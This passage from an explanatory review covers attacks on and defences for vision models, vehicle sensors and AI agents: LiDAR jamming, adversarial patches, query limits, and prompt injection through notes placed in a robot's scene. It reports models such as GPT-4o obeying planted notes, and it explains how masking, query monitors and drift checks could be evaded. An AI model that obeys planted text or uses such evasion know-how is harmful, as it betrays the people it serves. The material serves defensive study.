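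Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*, try to recover the real echoes instead. These still reach the sensor when an attacker floods it with false pulses, but a LiDAR normally keeps only the strongest peak in each recording. Many LiDARs record from several directions at once. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so the same false pulses appear in all the simultaneous recordings, whereas real echoes arrive at different times depending on what each laser hit. A neural network uses these differences to label and erase the false pulses. The software then takes the strongest remaining peak.

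In simulated attacks, the network recovered at least 82% of the points, compared with at most 46% for the seemingly easier method of subtracting the average of the simultaneous recordings. The researchers then worked with a manufacturer on a LiDAR that outputs its full recordings, and attacked it with real lasers. The network recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles in static scenes and 73% while driving at up to 30.5 km/h. It processed about 32 scans a second on a high-end graphics card, faster than the 10 to 20 that driving software typically needs. The main drawback is that the defence needs a LiDAR that outputs data ordinary ones discard.

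Both teams include researchers who helped develop the flood attack, and both used it in their tests on real sensors. Neither result shows what would happen if an attacker varied the brightness of the false pulses to imitate real echoes.

### Training on attacks

A sticker or a printed pattern reaches the camera as ordinary light, so the model has to cope with it. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct answers. Using the earlier notation, with θ for the model's weights, L for its error and y for the correct label, the developer looks for the θ that minimises

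average over (x, y) of [ max over d in S of L( f_θ(x + d), y ) ]

The inner part searches for the most damaging change d the attacker could make, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the damage. Training takes much longer because every step includes an attack. The model also learns to resist only the changes in S, so training against faint noise may not help against a bright patch. Because the search for d is approximate, a better attack may find a change that training missed. Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that many such methods for vehicles have no guarantee, and that adaptive attacks remain a serious problem for them.

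### Guarantees against patches

A certified defence proves that no patch up to a certain size can change the model's answer on a given picture. PatchCleanser, published in 2022, does this by covering parts of the picture with masks. The masks overlap so that any patch within the size limit fits completely under at least one of them.

Suppose the model labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. Whatever patch the attacker adds, one mask hides it completely, so the masked picture is the same as it would be without the patch. The model gives the correct label under that mask, and keeps giving it wherever the software places a second mask. A wrong label can't stay the same under every second mask, because one of them would hide the patch and bring back the correct label. The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker designed the patch, so it covers adaptive attacks too.

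Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that this defence guaranteed a correct reading for only 4.8% of pictures of German road signs, because a mask over the middle of a sign can hide the symbol that distinguishes it. With a smaller network, it guaranteed none of the 651 speed-limit signs, since 30, 50 and 80 look alike without their digits. The researchers then trained the model on pictures covered by pairs of the same masks, and the share of pictures guaranteed rose to 60.0%.

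| Defence | Pictures | Largest patch, as share of picture | Correct on normal pictures | Guaranteed correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE | ImageNet | 0.5% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| PatchCURE | ImageNet | 2% | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| PatchCleanser, ordinary training | Road signs | 2.4% | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| PatchCleanser, training with masks | Road signs | 2.4% | 93.7% | 60.0% |

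The first row comes from *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025). The results for PatchCURE, a more efficient successor, come from *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The models differ, so small differences between rows mean little. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports guarantees for up to 13.4 percentage points more pictures than PatchCleanser, using one round of masks instead of two.

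If a road sign 75 cm wide filled the picture, a patch covering 2.4% of it would be a square about 12 cm wide. The guarantee covers only one such patch, so a guarantee of this kind wouldn't have applied to the best-known attack in the field, in which Eykholt and colleagues put several stickers on a stop sign. Zhou and colleagues report that neither of the two established defences they compared could guarantee a single picture against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels, each about 4.6% of the picture.

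The defence also reduces accuracy when nobody is attacking. An ordinary model with no defence got 99.2% of the road signs right, while the model trained with masks and running the defence got 93.7%, making about eight times as many errors. The software may also have to run the model up to 666 times per picture, once for each combination of the 36 masks.

When Saxena and colleagues attacked the road-sign pictures with digital patches, the defended model still classified 85.7% of them correctly. They had designed the patches against the undefended model, so an attacker who took the defence into account might push the figure lower, though not below the guaranteed 60.0%.

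On the road, a car's software also may not detect that a picture already contains a patch, but the guarantees of PatchCleanser and PatchCURE apply to clean pictures. Zhou and colleagues proved that once a patch has fooled the underlying model, these defences may recover the correct label but can't certify it. Their method, MRCert, uses up to four masks at once and can certify some of these labels, which would let a car's software identify answers it can trust. With patches covering 0.5% of the picture, it returned a certified correct label for 35.1% of the ImageNet pictures that had fooled the underlying model. But with 2% patches, MRCert guaranteed 39.5% of clean pictures, compared with 53.4% for PatchCURE.

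### Scores, queries and accounts

The company that runs a product can also make its model harder to study by hiding scores, limiting queries, looking for suspicious patterns and checking who opens an account. Each of these measures affects different attackers.

| Measure | What it slows | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding scores | Estimating gradients, copying a filter, impersonating a face from match scores | Attacks that use only labels, patches built on a surrogate, planted text |
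| Limiting queries | Forcing a chosen label, copying a model | Attacks that need a few dozen queries or none |
| Monitoring queries | Repeated probing around one input | Varied questions sent to copy a model |
| Checking accounts | Spreading queries over many accounts | Anyone who attacks without an account |

The score-based attack by Ilyas and colleagues took a median of 11,550 queries, so a limit of 1,000 queries a day would stretch it to 12 days. Their label-only version would take more than seven years. An attacker with twelve accounts could finish the score-based attack in a day, so a limit does little unless the company can stop one person from opening many accounts. A limit of this size would not affect the newer attacks that need about 20 queries to cause any wrong label.

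In most query attacks, the attacker sends many slightly different versions of one picture to estimate a gradient or follow a decision boundary. A monitor can look for this pattern by storing a compact fingerprint of each recent query and raising an alarm when one account sends too many that nearly match. An attacker who knows this can spread the queries over several accounts, or make them differ more and learn less from each answer. Honest customers also send near-duplicates, such as successive frames from a security camera, so a strict monitor will block some legitimate queries.

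These measures don't affect an attacker who puts a sign in the street or sends a hostile email. The attacker may never query the product, and if they practise on their own copy, their queries can look like ordinary use.

### Warnings, second checks and masked text

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three defences against the 20 notes on their sorting table. The simplest was a warning in the prompt to ignore any instructions in the scene and follow only the operator's order. The second sent the finished plan back to the same model in a separate call, together with the picture and the order, and asked it to correct the plan if necessary. The third used text-recognition software to find writing in the picture and paint over it before the model saw it. The table gives the attack success rates.

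| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning in the prompt | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second check | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Text masking | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The warning nearly eliminated the problem on Gemini but not on GPT-4o. When given the order that stated the whole sorting rule, GPT-4o still obeyed two of the notes every time, a false calibration notice and a note that simply forbade the correct basket. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that the warning helped Gemini more because Gemini already tended to mention notes and explicitly reject them, whereas GPT-4o mostly resisted them without mentioning them. The weakness of the second check is that the checking model sees the same note as the planner. On Gemini, this check failed mostly on notes made to look like calibration or safety notices.

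None of the defences made the models worse at sorting when the note was harmless, but the task never required them to read anything. Text masking would be a poor choice for a robot that has to read labels to fetch medicine or find a shelf.

The researchers wrote the notes without any of these defences in mind and left optimised attacks to future work. Masking looks easiest to attack, because the attacker only needs writing that the model can read but the text-recognition software can't. Faint lettering might be enough. In Li and colleagues' experiment with text on walls, such software missed about one message in twelve.

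### The cost of ignoring every sign

A model that ignores all text in its surroundings will also miss useful warnings, such as a handwritten note about wet paint. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* uses the term "trust boundary confusion" for the difficulty of telling helpful text from hostile text. One of the defences it tested was a filter that removed every instruction found in a picture. On an image-editing agent run by GPT-4o, the filter reduced the share of misleading text that the agent followed from 7.8% to 0%, but it also reduced the share of helpful text that the agent followed, such as copyright warnings, from 55.9% to 0%.

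The paper proposes splitting the work between three model calls. An observer writes down all the text and symbols in the picture, a judge compares them with the user's request and decides whether they are helpful or misleading, and a planner acts on that decision. With this arrangement, the same agent followed 1.1% of the misleading text and 99.0% of the helpful text. On the physical robot arm, the system warned the user about the paint and ignored the irrelevant artwork.

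Both added steps seem necessary. In one set of tests, adding only the observer raised the share of misleading text that Gemini 2.5 Pro followed from 5.5% to 36.0%, perhaps because the model gives more weight to written-out text than to text in a picture. With only the judge, Gemini followed almost none of the helpful text, but with both steps it followed all of the helpful text and 0.7% of the misleading text. The defence worked less well on DeepSeek's small model, which followed only 38% of the helpful text. Making three calls instead of one may also be too slow for a moving car.

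If the judge classifies a text as helpful, the planner no longer receives the user's request and follows only that text. An attacker mainly has to deceive the judge, by making a hostile sign look like a legitimate warning. The paper argues that the attacker would have to deceive the observer too, but the observer is supposed to copy out everything it sees. The comparison reused the misleading texts from the paper's attacks on the unprotected agent, so the low success rates don't show how well the judge would resist a sign written to deceive it.

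The arrangement was much weaker against invisible noise computed from a Qwen model's weights. It reduced the attack's success rate from 94.2% to 56.2%, while compressing the picture as a JPEG reduced it to 3.6%. Noise designed to survive compression succeeded 8.0% of the time after compression.

### Separating instructions from data

A product can also prevent outside text from choosing the model's actions, instead of relying on a model to judge the text. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), does this for assistants that use tools. One language model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program. A second model reads the emails and documents, but it can't use tools and can only fill in values the program needs, such as a name or a date. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and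 checks it against a set of rules before every action.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to send a colleague the report mentioned in their last email. Text planted in the email can't add a step that forwards the user's passwords, because the program was complete before any model read the email. The text could still name the wrong report. If somebody has written a rule against sending files to people who aren't allowed to see them, that rule might then stop the assistant from sending it.

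CaMeL completed 77% of the simulated assistant tasks in a benchmark, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. CaMeL doesn't stop planted text from making a summary false, since the second model still has to read the text to summarise it. The design is better suited to jobs that can be planned in advance. For example, an assistant can often plan a payment before it opens the invoice. A delivery robot can't plan its whole route before it sees that a road is closed, and if it lets signs change its plan, a hostile sign may be able to change it too.

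Defences that rely on a model recognising an attack have often failed against attackers who adapt. In Anthropic's coding tests, for example, a newer automated attacker succeeded about six times as often as an older one against the same safeguards. A rule that software enforces doesn't weaken in this way, although an attacker can look for an action the rule doesn't cover.

### Checks across time and between sensors

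When a false signal does fool one part of a machine, another part may contradict it. Nagata and colleagues built such a check against their own moving-wall attack on LiDAR positioning. Motion sensors and wheel counters also track a vehicle's movement, and false laser echoes don't affect them. The software compares the two estimates and computes

D = w_1 × (difference in direction) + w_2 × (difference in speed)

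where w_1 and w_2 are weights that the researchers tuned in simulation. If D exceeds a threshold, the vehicle stops using the LiDAR position and relies on its motion sensors. When the attack ends, it restarts the LiDAR positioning from its best estimate of where it is.

In simulation, 96% of the alarms were correct and the check caught 97% of the errors caused by attacks. The share of correct alarms would be much lower on the road, because it depends on how common attacks are. If half of the test samples were under attack, the check raised false alarms on about 4% of the normal ones. At the same error rates, if one sample in 10,000 were under attack, more than 99% of alarms would be false.

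False alarms matter because motion sensors drift. A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second with a heading error of half a degree would be 29 cm off course after just over three seconds. Nagata and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which a deviation of that size could take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road. They also say the weights are hard to choose for an unfamiliar route. An attacker might avoid the alarm by shifting the position slowly enough to keep D below the threshold. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe satellite-positioning attacks that already work this way, starting with small errors and letting them grow.

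Other checks use the fact that attackers often can't place an error precisely or maintain it from frame to frame. A real car blocks the laser, so echoes from directly behind a supposed car suggest that the car isn't there. Software can also reject an object that appears in only one frame or moves in an impossible way. But waiting for more frames delays the response. At 60 km/h and ten frames a second, a car travels about 8 metres while it waits for five frames. Remembering road signs makes it harder for an attacker to hide a real sign from the car, but easier to fool the car with a false one.

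Sensor fusion is a check of this kind, though an attack can target several sensors or the one that most affects the result. Vehicles can also compare what they detect with what nearby vehicles detect. Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that this comparison depends on the quality of the connection and on whether the other vehicles can be trusted.

### Limits and confirmations

A limit on actions can work without detecting the attack. A robot's controller, for instance, can cap the robot's speed and force regardless of its plan. But such limits also prevent some legitimate actions, such as moving quickly in an emergency, and they don't stop harmful actions that look normal. A sorting robot can put a banana in the wrong basket without exceeding its permitted speed or force. Zhang, Luo and colleagues similarly conclude that software that monitors a vehicle's planned movements works best against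 large or lasting deviations and may miss subtle ones.

Asking users to confirm sensitive actions, as Gemini does, can catch some of these cases because users know what they asked for. This protects them less when the product asks often. If it asks 20 times a day and one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, a user will approve legitimate requests for an average of 500 days before seeing a hostile one, and may have stopped reading them by then. An attacker can also try to make the request look routine.

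Confirmation works best for actions that are rare, serious and slow, such as a bank transfer or unlocking a door. It's much less useful in a moving car. At 60 km/h, a car travels 33 metres if the driver takes two seconds to read and answer a question.
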